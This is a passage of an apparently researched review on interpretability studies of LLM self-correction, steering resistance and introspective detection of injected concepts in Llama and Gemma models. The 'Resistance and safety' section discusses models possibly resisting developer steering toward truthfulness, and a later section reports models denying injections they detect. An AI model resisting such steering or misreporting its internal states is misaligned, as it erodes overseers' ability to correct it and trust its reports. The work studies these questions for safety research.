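These attention heads also do some of an evaluator's work. A mismatch shows that the solution contradicts itself, which may leave little to judge. In the higher layers, the circuit mainly connects MLP layers at the end of the prompt to the output. These MLP layers are the closest thing to an output stage. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not disable or steer them separately, so the verdict could form in these layers, in the heads or across both.

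In the CountDown model, the heads that attend to the target are again both sensor and evaluator. The "success" and "incorrect" vectors fall between an evaluator and an output stage, because they encode a verdict and directly promote words that express it. Lee and colleagues showed in a few examples that steering along the probe direction could change the verdict the model wrote. With a target of 46, the steered model reached 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!" In another example, it first presented a wrong result as a success, then wrote "No luck" and continued. These examples don't show whether steering changed the model's judgment or directly made words of success more likely.

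The roles may also overlap. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) traced how models apply logical rules and found that "reading" heads passed information to "decision" heads. This division resembles the one between sensors and evaluators, but many heads performed several subtasks, and some decision heads combined information from different parts of the process.

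Neither arithmetic study identifies a component that produces a corrected answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues' task ends with the verdict. In CountDown, the verdict affects whether the model stops or tries another combination, but this could happen because the model reads the word "not" in its own text. The next attempt also need not repair anything in the previous one.

### Beyond small models and matching numbers

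Both tasks supply a number to compare with the answer. Lee and colleagues call this kind of check "context-based verification" and contrast it with "prior-based verification", which draws on general knowledge. Judging a trivia answer usually requires prior-based verification. Lee and colleagues speculate that both kinds use similar internal directions, but they tested only context-based verification.

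Larger models also tend to accept errors that agree with the surrounding text. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, edited 720 correct solutions to math problems and asked three reasoning models to judge them. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B usually rejected a solution when only its final answer had been changed, but accepted it more often when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the working.

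This resembles the failure with 16 apples, but the larger judges did not simply check every number for consistency. Taşaltı and colleagues changed one number in the middle of each solution, so that it no longer fitted the steps around it, and left the final answer correct. V4-Flash still accepted 93% of the solutions and Qwen3.6 accepted 98%, the same as for the unedited versions. The experiment measured only the verdicts, so these two models may make this kind of mistake through different mechanisms than the small models do.

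Probes alone will not identify the relevant heads in larger models. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) identified heads whose activity distinguishes behaviours such as verification from straightforward reasoning, but this is only a correlation. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) found that most heads in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters carried information about whether an answer would be correct, but few had a useful effect on the output. Steering the heads that best predicted correctness reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 40.8% to 23.6%. Choosing heads by their estimated effect on the output worked much better, but this intervention led the models to work through a problem and did not test whether they could check an answer.

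## Steering a model off topic and removing the features that bring it back

The arithmetic studies traced how a model evaluates an answer, but not how it produces a better one. McKenzie and colleagues measured correction by steering Llama-3.3-70B off topic in thousands of responses, like the one about probability and body positions, and counting how often it returned to the topic. They then removed some of the model's internal features to see whether it recovered less often. They use "endogenous steering resistance" to mean recovery that starts inside the model while the steering is still on.

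Removing 26 features made restarts about a quarter less common, but the experiment is better evidence that the model responds to text than that it monitors its internal state.

### Pushing the model off topic

The 38 prompts ask for everyday explanations, such as how to add two fractions, fold a fitted sheet or write a resume. For each response, McKenzie and colleagues picked a sparse autoencoder feature at random and added its direction to the residual stream at every token Llama generated. Before each pick, they excluded the 100 features most active in a normal answer to the prompt, since those might be relevant to it, and features with abstract labels, because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal.

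Weak steering has little effect and strong steering produces gibberish, so the strength was tuned separately for each feature until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Unsteered answers averaged about 91. In a separate sweep of ten strengths, restarts were most common just below the tuned strength. Even there, they occurred in only 2.7% of about 226 responses, or roughly six, so exactly how the restart rate varies with strength is uncertain.

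Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts and scored them. It counted a new attempt only where Llama explicitly started over, with words such as "Wait, that's not right". A restart counted as a recovery if the last attempt scored higher than the first by any margin. Four other judge models regraded a sample of the responses, and pairs of judges agreed 90–96% of the time on whether a response contained more than one attempt.

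None of the five models restarted without steering. When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and recovered in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts helped. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models recovered in under 1% of responses, and the smallest Gemma restarted five times in 4,948 responses. Scale, architecture or training could explain the difference, but five models are too few to tell.

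The type of steering direction seems to matter little. McKenzie and colleagues also built directions without an autoencoder, from Llama's internal activity on the titles of random Wikipedia articles. Llama recovered in 3.6% of the 278 responses steered with these directions (95% interval 2.0% to 6.5%).

These rates leave out recoveries without a restart phrase. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for a gradual return to the topic, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to responses that the judge rated 8 or more. Some resistance may never show in the text, since later layers may pull steered activity back towards its natural range, as *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes.

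Llama restarted more often when the prompt also told it to stop and return to the question if it noticed that it was drifting. Restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of responses, and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts helped in both cases, so the instruction made Llama more likely to restart but no better at correcting itself once it did. In signal detection terms, the instruction may have lowered Llama's criterion for restarting, raised its sensitivity to drift, or both. The unsteered control used only the plain prompts, so there is no false-alarm rate with the instruction to separate these explanations.

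### Choosing 26 features

To find features that might detect off-topic text, McKenzie and colleagues took one normal answer to each of the 38 prompts and shuffled the answers, so that a question about fractions might be paired with an answer about laundry. They then searched for features whose activity differed between the matched and shuffled pairs. Because both groups contained the same answers, a feature that differs between them should depend on how the answer relates to the question, not only on the answer's topic.

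The search returned 26 features, but only 14 were significantly more active in the shuffled pairs, and eight tended to be more active in the matched pairs. Some of the features that responded most strongly have labels with no apparent connection to errors, such as "Document structure and formatting tokens". Others have labels that suggest a role in correction but barely responded to the mismatch. One of these, labelled as expressions of dismay or realising mistakes, was very slightly more active when the answer matched the question.

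McKenzie and colleagues also measured the features' activity in 146 recoveries. Average activity in the off-topic part was 4.4 times as high as in 50 responses that Llama got right the first time, and it was still 2.1 times as high after the correction. This is hard to interpret because the comparison responses neither went off topic nor restarted. Off-topic responses in which Llama never restarted would be a more informative comparison. If the features were just as active there, they would track the off-topic text without predicting a restart.

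The timing doesn't suggest that the 26 ablated features act as a simple alarm either. An alarm that triggers the restart phrase should stay active until Llama writes it, but these features' average activity began to fall before then. McKenzie and colleagues found a separate group of features by searching the labels for words such as "apologize" and "mistake". Activity in that group rose as the restart approached and peaked shortly after it began. An output stage might behave this way, but the ablation experiment didn't target those features.

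The steering itself might also affect the features. The autoencoder reads layer 50, but the steering is added at layer 33 because this gave more coherent responses than steering at layer 50. By layer 50, the residual stream contains both Llama's representation of the text and the effects of the added direction, so high feature activity could come from either.

### Removing the features

For the ablation, the program subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream:

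*h′ = h − f₁d₁ − f₂d₂ − … − f₂₆d₂₆*

Here *d* is a feature's direction and *f* its current activity. The steering continued as before.

| Features removed | Responses | Restarted | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Original 38 prompts* | | | |
| None | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| All 26 selected features | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features (three sets) | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| *20 new prompts* | | | |
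| None | 239 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| The 18 more active in shuffled pairs | 239 | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| The 8 more active in matched pairs | 240 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| All 26 selected features | 238 | 5.9% | 3.8% |

On the original prompts, restarts fell by 1.9 percentage points. If every response were independent, with about 4,876 in each group, the standard error of this difference would be

*√[(0.074 × 0.926 + 0.055 × 0.945) / 4,876] ≈ 0.0050*

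or 0.5 percentage points. The fall is almost four times as large, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 2.9 points. The fall in recoveries, 1.0 point, is 2.8 times its standard error.

But the responses are not independent, because each prompt appears about 128 times in each group. If Llama restarts unusually often on a few prompts, and the ablation works unusually well on those, thousands of responses carry less information than their number suggests. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by

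*√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]*

where *m* is the number of responses per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. Both groups used the same prompts, which cancels part of this correlation. If the part that remained were only 0.02, the standard error would still rise to about 0.94 points, and the fall in restarts would be just twice as large. Resampling whole prompts instead of single responses would give a more trustworthy interval. The responses may also share steering features, which raises the same problem.

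The effect is probably real, because removing random features did not reduce restarts. McKenzie and colleagues matched the random features to the selected ones by how often and how strongly they were active in unsteered answers. But the selected features were far more active than usual during off-topic text, so removing them may have taken more out of the residual stream than removing the random ones did. Matching the features by their activity during steered responses would be a fairer control.

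The ablation also left the first attempts about as bad as before. They scored 27.4 on average with it and 26.3 without it. So it didn't reduce restarts by preventing the mistakes that Llama would have corrected.

McKenzie and colleagues had chosen the features on the same 38 prompts that they used to test the ablation, so they repeated the test on 20 new prompts about subjects such as biology, history and economics. They report that every ablation reduced recoveries by 30–45%, but with all 26 features removed, the recovery rate fell by only 24%, from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from 12 responses to 9. Restarts fell from 23 to 14, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. The results on the new prompts are in the same direction as those on the old ones, but they are weak evidence on their own.

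If the features were detectors of off-topic text, removing the 18 that were more active in shuffled pairs should reduce restarts, and removing the other eight should not. Removing either group reduced restarts by a similar amount, which McKenzie and colleagues had not predicted. They suggest that the smaller group might contain inhibitory or gating features, but the numbers might also be too small to separate the two groups.

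About three quarters of the restarts remained after all 26 features were removed. Hodgeson (2026), in *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an essay from AE Studio, where most of the researchers work, concludes that detection is far more distributed than these features capture. That may be right, but the autoencoder covers only one layer, so a compact mechanism in another layer could also explain the result. The autoencoder may also miss features in the layer it covers, and other components may have compensated for the removed features.

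The ablation also does not show which role the 26 features play. Some may be sensors that respond to a mismatch. Others, such as those labelled as markers of hesitation and uncertainty, might directly make words like "Wait" more likely. Removing either kind would reduce restarts. McKenzie and colleagues did not amplify the features in ordinary answers, which would have helped to distinguish the two kinds. The result therefore shows that the features as a group contribute to restarts, but it gives almost no evidence about a separate evaluator.

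### Reading the text is enough

A steered model could detect that something is wrong from the unusual activity inside the network or from the off-topic words in its response. To separate these two sources of evidence, McKenzie and colleagues copied the first part of a steered response into an unsteered run and let Llama continue from there. This kept the words the same while removing the disturbance.

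Llama restarted in 7.0% of 200 responses after 500 characters of off-topic text, and in 13.5% of 192 responses after 1,100 characters. The rate was 11.3% after 1,500 characters and 11.9% after 2,000. About 95% of these restarts improved the answer. When Llama was steered throughout its responses to the same prompts, it restarted in only 2–3% of them, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

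Reading the text is thus enough to trigger a restart. The comparison doesn't rule out that the model also responds to the steering itself during the steered run, but the results can be explained without this. If anything, steering seems to hinder self-correction. It could make the problem harder to detect, make "Wait" less likely after detection, or pull the second attempt off topic again. The lower success rate is good evidence for the last of these effects.

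The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The steered rate of 2–3% is well below the 7.4% in the main experiment, and the researchers did not keep separate steered counts for each length of text. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on that comparison, because an unsteered model restarted only when it had off-topic text to continue.

Llama may have returned to the question without recognising the planted text as foreign. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted opinions into the replies of eight models, for example making a model that preferred indie games argue for blockbusters. They measured whether the model returned to its usual preference and whether, when asked, it said that the text was not its own. The two were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.08). Models were much more likely to abandon an inserted position if it contradicted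 their usual preference, so a conflict in content can be enough to make a model change course. In Llama's case, the conflict was between the question and an off-topic answer.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, describe an internal signal that might contribute. They worked with a related model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and measured two quantities:

*surprise = −log p(word just read)*

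*entropy = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next words*

Surprise is high when the model gave a low probability to the word it has just read. Entropy is high when the model is unsure what comes next. G. and Lindsey grouped internal states by the surprise of the latest word and steered the model towards the average state of each group. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards low surprise reduced it. The model therefore has an internal representation of surprise that affects its output.

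Higher entropy usually makes unlikely words more probable, and "Wait" could be one of them, although G. and Lindsey did not measure restarts. The surprise signal might also explain why the steered model restarted less often. Steering makes off-topic words more probable, so the signal should be weaker in the steered model than in an unsteered copy. Researchers could test this by measuring the signal in both runs and then suppressing it in the unsteered one. If restarts became rarer while the text stayed the same, the signal would be a good candidate for a sensor.

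### Staying on topic after the restart

The steering continues after Llama restarts its answer, so Llama also has to keep the second attempt on topic. One explanation for how it does this is ordinary text continuation. Once the response contains a few sentences about probability, more become likely, even without any continuing correction.

McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries by giving the steered model an on-topic opening of matched length and scoring what it wrote next.

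| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered, with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Steered, after a matched on-topic opening | 30.4 |
| Steered, after Llama's own correction | 54.5 |

The supplied opening raised the score by 21.8 points, and Llama's own correction raised it by 45.8. On-topic text therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that text continuation cannot fully explain how Llama stays on topic.

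The remaining 24 points are not a clean measure of an internal mechanism. The researchers studied cases in which Llama had recovered, which selected for successful corrections. The supplied openings were not selected this way. The starting score of 8.7 is also far below the main experiment's first-attempt average of 26.3, as expected if cases were chosen partly because the first attempt failed. Selection could therefore have widened the gap by both lowering the starting score and raising the corrected score.

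After a real correction, the text also contains a bad attempt and a statement that it was a mistake, which an on-topic opening alone lacks. In the probability example, Llama wrote that its methods were "not real", which probably discourages further talk of body positions. A stronger control would supply the failed attempt, the apology and a new opening together, then sample many continuations and count both failures and successes. This would show how much of the gap comes from the words and how much from choosing successful cases.

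### From "detectors" to associated features

In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, McKenzie and colleagues called the 26 features "off-topic detectors" and presented the ablation as evidence for "dedicated internal consistency-checking circuits". In the version for ICML, a major machine-learning conference, they call the features "self-correction-associated latents" and no longer claim to have found a clean detection circuit.

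The first version already reported that about half of the features did not behave like detectors, but kept the name for convenience. The test on new prompts made the name harder to defend, because removing the features that tended to respond in the opposite direction from a detector also reduced restarts. The word "circuit" also implies a set of connected components, but the researchers had removed a group of features from a single layer without tracing what activates them or which later components they affect.

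The researchers analysed the prefilling control while responding to peer reviewers, and it also undermined part of their original explanation. The February version attributed self-correction to "detecting deviation from expected activation patterns", but an unsteered copy of Llama restarted its answer without any such deviation.

The older wording about dedicated circuits is still in use. AE Studio's *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast* repeated the claim in March 2026. The researchers' project page lists the paper as accepted at ICML but still describes "circuits that drive the behavior".

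### Training a smaller model to restart

McKenzie and colleagues also tried to teach self-correction to Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely restarts on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote training examples that began off topic, admitted the mistake and then answered properly. One began explaining fractions, drifted into Roman aqueducts and restarted. The training updates excluded the off-topic part, so the model learned to write the correction but not the digression. The researchers mixed these examples with normal answers in nine proportions, from 10% to 90%, and recalibrated the steering strength for each trained model.

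As the proportion of self-correction examples grew, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. Recoveries rose from 0.4% of responses before training to 18.3% because the model made more attempts. The success rate stayed flat even though the training examples included good answers to the 38 test prompts.

This result separates the restart phrase from the ability to produce better content. It doesn't show whether the trained model became better at detecting problems. The researchers had calibrated the steering to make most first attempts poor, so a model that restarted at random would often have had room to improve. Counting restarts in the trained model's unsteered answers would show whether it had learned when to write "Wait" or only to write it more often.

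Training a model to notice steering can make it easier to steer. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to report an injected concept, then steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the original models did. At high steering strengths, the original models often produced garbled text, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training may also have weakened the models in other ways, but learning to detect steering did not make them resistant to it.

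### Resistance and safety

McKenzie and colleagues see both a benefit and a risk in steering resistance. A model that returns to its task might withstand an attacker who tampers with its internal activity. But developers also use steering to make models more truthful or to suppress toxic output, and a model might resist that too. The experiments used harmless distractions, so they don't show whether either would happen.

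The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* goes further, warning developers to prepare for steering to fail. Its author tried to steer Gemma 3 models into giving wrong answers, such as calling a caracara (a falcon) an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. This may not involve self-correction. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, and a commenter objected that the test used only the simplest kind of steering.

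Llama's explicit recoveries do little to protect it from attackers who steer it and, so far, do little to hinder developers who steer it. At the calibrated strength, more than 96% of steered responses contained no successful restart. McKenzie and colleagues excluded abstract features from the experiment, so the figure may be higher for safety steering, which often targets abstract qualities such as honesty.

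## Tracing how a model reports a disturbance in its own activations

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit in Gemma 3 27B for reporting whether someone has tampered with the model's internal activity. McKenzie and colleagues studied a different task and did not trace a circuit for their 26 features. Of all the studies of self-monitoring, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the most complete chain from a detector to a decision. Because Gemma only reports the disturbance and does not correct anything, the results are evidence about sensors and evaluators, but about the output stage only as far as the word "Yes" or "No".

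### Injecting a concept and asking about it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduces a method called concept injection. The experimenter adds a direction for a concept such as "bread" to the model's residual stream and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms.

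Macar and colleagues computed each direction from Gemma's hidden states:

*v = h("Tell me about bread") − average h for 100 other words*

They multiplied this vector by four and added it at layer 37 of 62. In the prompt, they told Gemma that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Another language model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as failures.

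Across 500 concepts, Gemma reported an injection in 38.2% of the trials that had one and in none of the trials that didn't. It reported the injection at least 90% of the time for 55 concepts, including garlic every time, and never for 63 others, including silk. When the concept was irony, Gemma denied noticing anything but compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke, so the injected vector had changed what it wrote without producing a report. The absence of false alarms holds for prompts numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10", but "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report a thought about apples when nothing had been injected.

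Macar and colleagues tested separately whether Gemma could name the injected concept. They began its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let it finish the sentence. Naming the concept correctly is less surprising than detecting it, because adding a "bread" direction near the end of the network makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model monitors anything. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* calls this problem "causal bypassing", in which an intervention can produce an accurate report by a route that skips the internal state being reported. Detection is harder to explain this way, since nothing about bread suggests the answer "Yes".

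Detection worked best when the vector was injected into the middle layers, while naming kept improving as the injection moved towards the late layers.

### Narrowing the search to layer 45

Macar and colleagues looked for the components responsible for detection by replacing the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its average from undisturbed runs. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its disturbed output into an undisturbed run.

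Replacing whole attention layers had little effect. The researchers also tested the 50 heads with the largest estimated influence. They trained probes to tell readily detected concepts from the others, using the residual stream before and after each head's contribution. The contribution lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points. They conclude that no single head is critical. The probes are a weak test of this, because a head could pass on information that the residual stream already contains without changing the probe's accuracy, but the result for whole layers is consistent with the conclusion.

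Next they needed to see inside the MLP layers, and for this they used transcoders. A transcoder uses sparse features like an autoencoder's, but it imitates an MLP layer, reading the layer's input *x* and predicting its output:

*fᵢ = φ(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)*

*MLP output ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*

The direction *eᵢ* determines what activates feature *i*, *dᵢ* is what the feature writes to the residual stream, *bᵢ* is a constant, and *φ* sets weak activity to zero. Each of Gemma's transcoders has about 262,000 features. A researcher can use *d* and *e* to estimate how one feature affects a later one. If the earlier feature's *d* and the later feature's *e* point in opposing directions, the earlier feature suppresses the later one.

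### Gates and evidence carriers

Macar and colleagues first looked for features that directly raise the logit of "No" relative to "Yes", and took the 200 strongest, which they call gates. The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, is active in ordinary text around emphatic uses of "no", as in "can't say no". During the experiment it was most active when the researchers injected nothing. Its activity fell as the injection grew stronger, whether they added or subtracted the concept vector, so a graph of activity against strength looks like an upside-down V.

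A single transcoder feature can't produce this shape from the injected vector alone, because its input *e · x* would only rise or only fall as the strength *s* increases. With two intermediate features it becomes easy:

*gate = g₀ − max(0, s) − max(0, −s) = g₀ − |s|*

One intermediate feature responds when the vector is added and the other when it is subtracted, and both suppress the gate. Macar and colleagues suspected that Gemma has many such features, each sensitive to disturbances in a different direction. They searched for features that became more active with stronger injections, were correlated with detection and naming, and wrote in a direction that suppresses the gates. They found hundreds of thousands, concentrated in the layers just after the injection, and called them evidence carriers. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite".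 Others, including several associated with interjections and abrupt transitions in informal writing, respond to many concepts.

Rescaling alone could explain part of the inverted V. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each MLP layer, so adding a large vector in any direction shrinks everything else, including whatever normally keeps the gate active. Distinguishing this effect from suppression by the carriers requires intervening on the carriers.

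### Switching the "No" back on

For each feature they wanted to alter, Macar and colleagues added a correction to the MLP layer's output:

*correction = (T − F)d*

Here *F* is the feature's current activity and *T* is its target activity. The paper calls the intervention "ablation" when *T* is the feature's value in an undisturbed run. A gate is more active in an undisturbed run than during an injection, so "ablating" it turns it up and restores the default "No", whereas ablation usually means turning a feature off. Patching instead lowers the gate in an undisturbed run to the value it had during an injection.

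| Intervention | Share of trials in which Gemma reported an injection |
|---|---|
| *During an injection* | |
| Restore the 200 gates to their undisturbed values | 39.5% → 10.1% |
| Restore 441,000 carriers to their undisturbed values | 38.6% → 13.8% |
| Restore the 200 features that most promote "Yes" | No meaningful change |
| *With no injection* | |
| Give the gates their disturbed values | Up to 25.1% |
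| Give the carriers their disturbed values | About 10.5% |
| Give the "Yes" features their disturbed values | Near zero |

A fall in gate activity is therefore necessary for most of Gemma's reports, and it alone can make Gemma claim an injection in up to a quarter of trials without one. Restoring the gates affected naming less than reporting. When the researchers restored them and supplied the opening of the reply, Gemma still named the concept in 46.2% of trials, down from 57.7%. So Gemma still had information about the concept when the gates kept it from reporting an injection.

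Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the gates. They picked features that push towards "No", so turning those up should produce more "No" answers. But they chose the "Yes" features by the same measure, and those made no difference. Gemma seems to answer "Yes" mainly by suppressing the "No" it would otherwise give.

The carriers are much more diffuse. The 441,000 in the table are about 7% of all the transcoder features in the layers examined, and removing only the top-ranked ones had modest effects. Intervening on so many features may remove much of the injection's effect on the network, so the fall in detection is weak evidence that these features have a special role. Their effect on the gate is better evidence. When Macar and colleagues restored all the carriers for the top gate, its activity roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts,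 even though the injected vector was still present. Restoring features with little estimated influence on the gate barely changed its activity, a difference that rescaling can't explain.

The same thing happened for "monuments", which Gemma never reported. The carriers for that concept suppressed the gate, but apparently not enough to overcome the default answer.

### How complete the chain is

The interventions are evidence that the carriers lower the gates and that lower gates produce "Yes". Removing the carriers' response also makes "Yes" rarer. These results don't establish how much of the carriers' effect on the answer passes through the gates. A direct test would restore the carriers to their undisturbed values while holding the gates at their disturbed values. If the carriers work through the gates, Gemma should still report injections.

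Macar and colleagues estimated this instead, using gradients. For a feature with activity *A*, an injection of strength *s* and an output measure *L*, they calculated

*contribution = (∂A/∂s) · (∂L/∂A)*

and added up the result as the strength rose from zero. A feature scores highly only if it responds to the injection and also influences the answer. The layer-45 gate was prominent in the resulting graph for "bread", which agrees with the interventions, though like attribution patching this is an estimate.

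Together, the carriers act as a detector of disturbances. Individually, many of them look more like ordinary concept features, since one that responds to geological terms presumably also responds to a paragraph about granite. The gates combine the carriers' evidence, as an evaluator would, and also push the model's output directly towards a particular word, as an output stage would. No experiment separated these two functions.

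The features also belong to the transcoder, which only approximates Gemma. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* and also criticise the use of a language model as judge. The distinction between gates and carriers depends on transcoders, although the finding about the layer-45 MLP doesn't. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. If that is true of the gates, researchers might be able to check this distinction fairly easily by repeating the interventions on Gemma's own neurons.

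### A task in which attention heads matter

Zou and colleagues avoided both problems by working with attention heads and a fixed set of answers. They gave three smaller models a prompt with ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one token or none, and asked the model to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". On average, the models picked the right position in 44–66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Random vectors of the same size produced below-chance accuracy. The 44–66% range overstates accuracy for typical concepts, because the researchers kept only the 300 that worked best in calibration. Llama-3.1-8B also named a position in 37% of trials with no injection.

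In each model, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it reported. When Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one position with the router heads' output from an injection at another, the model usually reported the position from the router heads' injection. Restoring the gate heads' undisturbed output suppressed the reports, even when the router heads still supplied a position.

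Zou and colleagues' result is compatible with the null result for heads in Gemma 3 27B, because Macar and colleagues tested heads one at a time, while Zou and colleagues searched for sets that work together. Reporting a position also requires attention heads, because only they can carry information from the altered token to the place where the model answers. Both studies found a separate stage that controls whether the model reports anything, though it is built from different parts in the two tasks.

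### Where the default answer comes from

Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The gate's inverted V was also much weaker in this base model. Macar and colleagues analyzed the base model with a transcoder trained on the post-trained model, which could have made the pattern less clear, but when they tested whole layers, they also found no component in the base model with a meaningful effect.

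Among versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of post-training, reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. After the earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, OLMo claimed injections more often when there were none. After DPO, false alarms fell to about zero, while OLMo still caught some injections.

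The researchers then trained the supervised version of OLMo themselves on 5,000 such pairs, which raised the detection rate to 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. Training it only to imitate the preferred replies left the detection rate 13.5 points below the false-alarm rate, and shuffling which reply was preferred made the two rates about equal. The subject of the pairs hardly mattered. Pairs about science or code were enough, so OLMo did not need examples of reporting injections. The same method worked less well on Gemma's base model. The best gap was 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished version, so something else in Gemma's post-training must contribute.

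Post-training also seems to make models deny injections they detect. Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse harmful requests and repeated the test with a weaker injection. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The removal may have increased Gemma's tendency to answer "Yes" more than its sensitivity, but *d′* can't be used to check this because it has no finite value when the false-alarm rate is zero. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It normally denied an injection, although the logit lens showed signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

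### Whether this is introspection

Researchers disagree about what these reports mean, and the word "introspection" adds to the confusion. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some scholars tie human introspection closely to consciousness, while others think it is an illusion.

The most skeptical explanation is that an injection makes "Yes" more likely whatever the question. A false-alarm rate of zero doesn't rule this out, because false alarms are measured on trials without an injection. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) attributes the apparent success of Llama-3.1-8B on yes-or-no questions to such a shift. Macar and colleagues cite a similar result in Mistral-22B, where steering raised "Yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts.

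They reply with two experiments showing that the detection signal isn't carried entirely by one direction in the residual stream that pushes Gemma towards "Yes". If it were, Gemma would detect the concepts whose vectors point that way. They took the direction that best separates detected from undetected concepts and swapped each vector's component along it with one from the other group. Detection of the usually detected concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0%, but swapping everything except that component reduced it almost as much, to 44.4%. They also injected the difference between two readily detected concepts, then the same vector reversed. In 23.3% of pairs, both versions triggered a report. A push along one direction can't explain this, because reversing the vector would reverse the push.

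In both cases, they rule out only a single linear push towards "Yes". The circuit still allows a nonlinear one, because its gates are general-purpose "No" features. A disturbance that suppresses them might also make Gemma answer "Yes" to other questions whose answer is no. Measuring the gates and the answers on such questions during an injection would test this. For now, the position task of Zou and colleagues is better evidence against a general push towards "Yes", because such a push can't explain how a model picks out one token in ten.

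Another objection is that the model might infer the disturbance from the text. Steering towards "bread" makes an ordinary sentence about neural networks look improbable, and the model could respond to that mismatch without any access to its own state. The surprise signal that G. and Lindsey found in a Llama model could supply evidence of such a mismatch. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested this idea, known as probability matching, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. According to Macar and colleagues, the tests suggest that it explains some but not all of the behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald also found that models often detect an injection and then name the wrong concept. Macar and colleagues see this as consistent with their own finding that detection and naming rely on largely different mechanisms, but it doesn't answer the objection about probability matching.

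Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the standard experiment can't show whether a model detects that someone altered its activations or only that its current state is unusual, because both are true in the same trials. They added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no injection. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. The evidence carriers may explain why. If a carrier for geological terms responds to text about granite as well as to an injected vector, a prompt that pushes strongly enough towards the concept might suppress the gates too. Nobody has reported measuring the gates under such prompts.

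Macar and colleagues describe what they found as "genuine anomaly detection", which puts them closer to Singh and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a second-order process that represents the model's own states, and cite the circuit as a first step towards it. Zou and colleagues consider anomaly detection compatible with introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change and doesn't simply translate it into an answer. The distinction matters less for self-correction, because a sensor only has to respond to a disturbance, and Gemma has a mechanism that does.

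*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), a survey published on 4 December, is the broadest replication so far, and its conclusions are sceptical. Shiller repeated earlier experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent self-knowledge. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine, and Shiller thinks those developers now have to show that their models are different. The work on Gemma came out months before the survey, so it doesn't address Shiller's findings. The gate experiments still show that Gemma's answer depends on particular internal activity, but this is compatible with most of Shiller's doubts about calling it introspection.

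### Better reports, no better at finding mistakes

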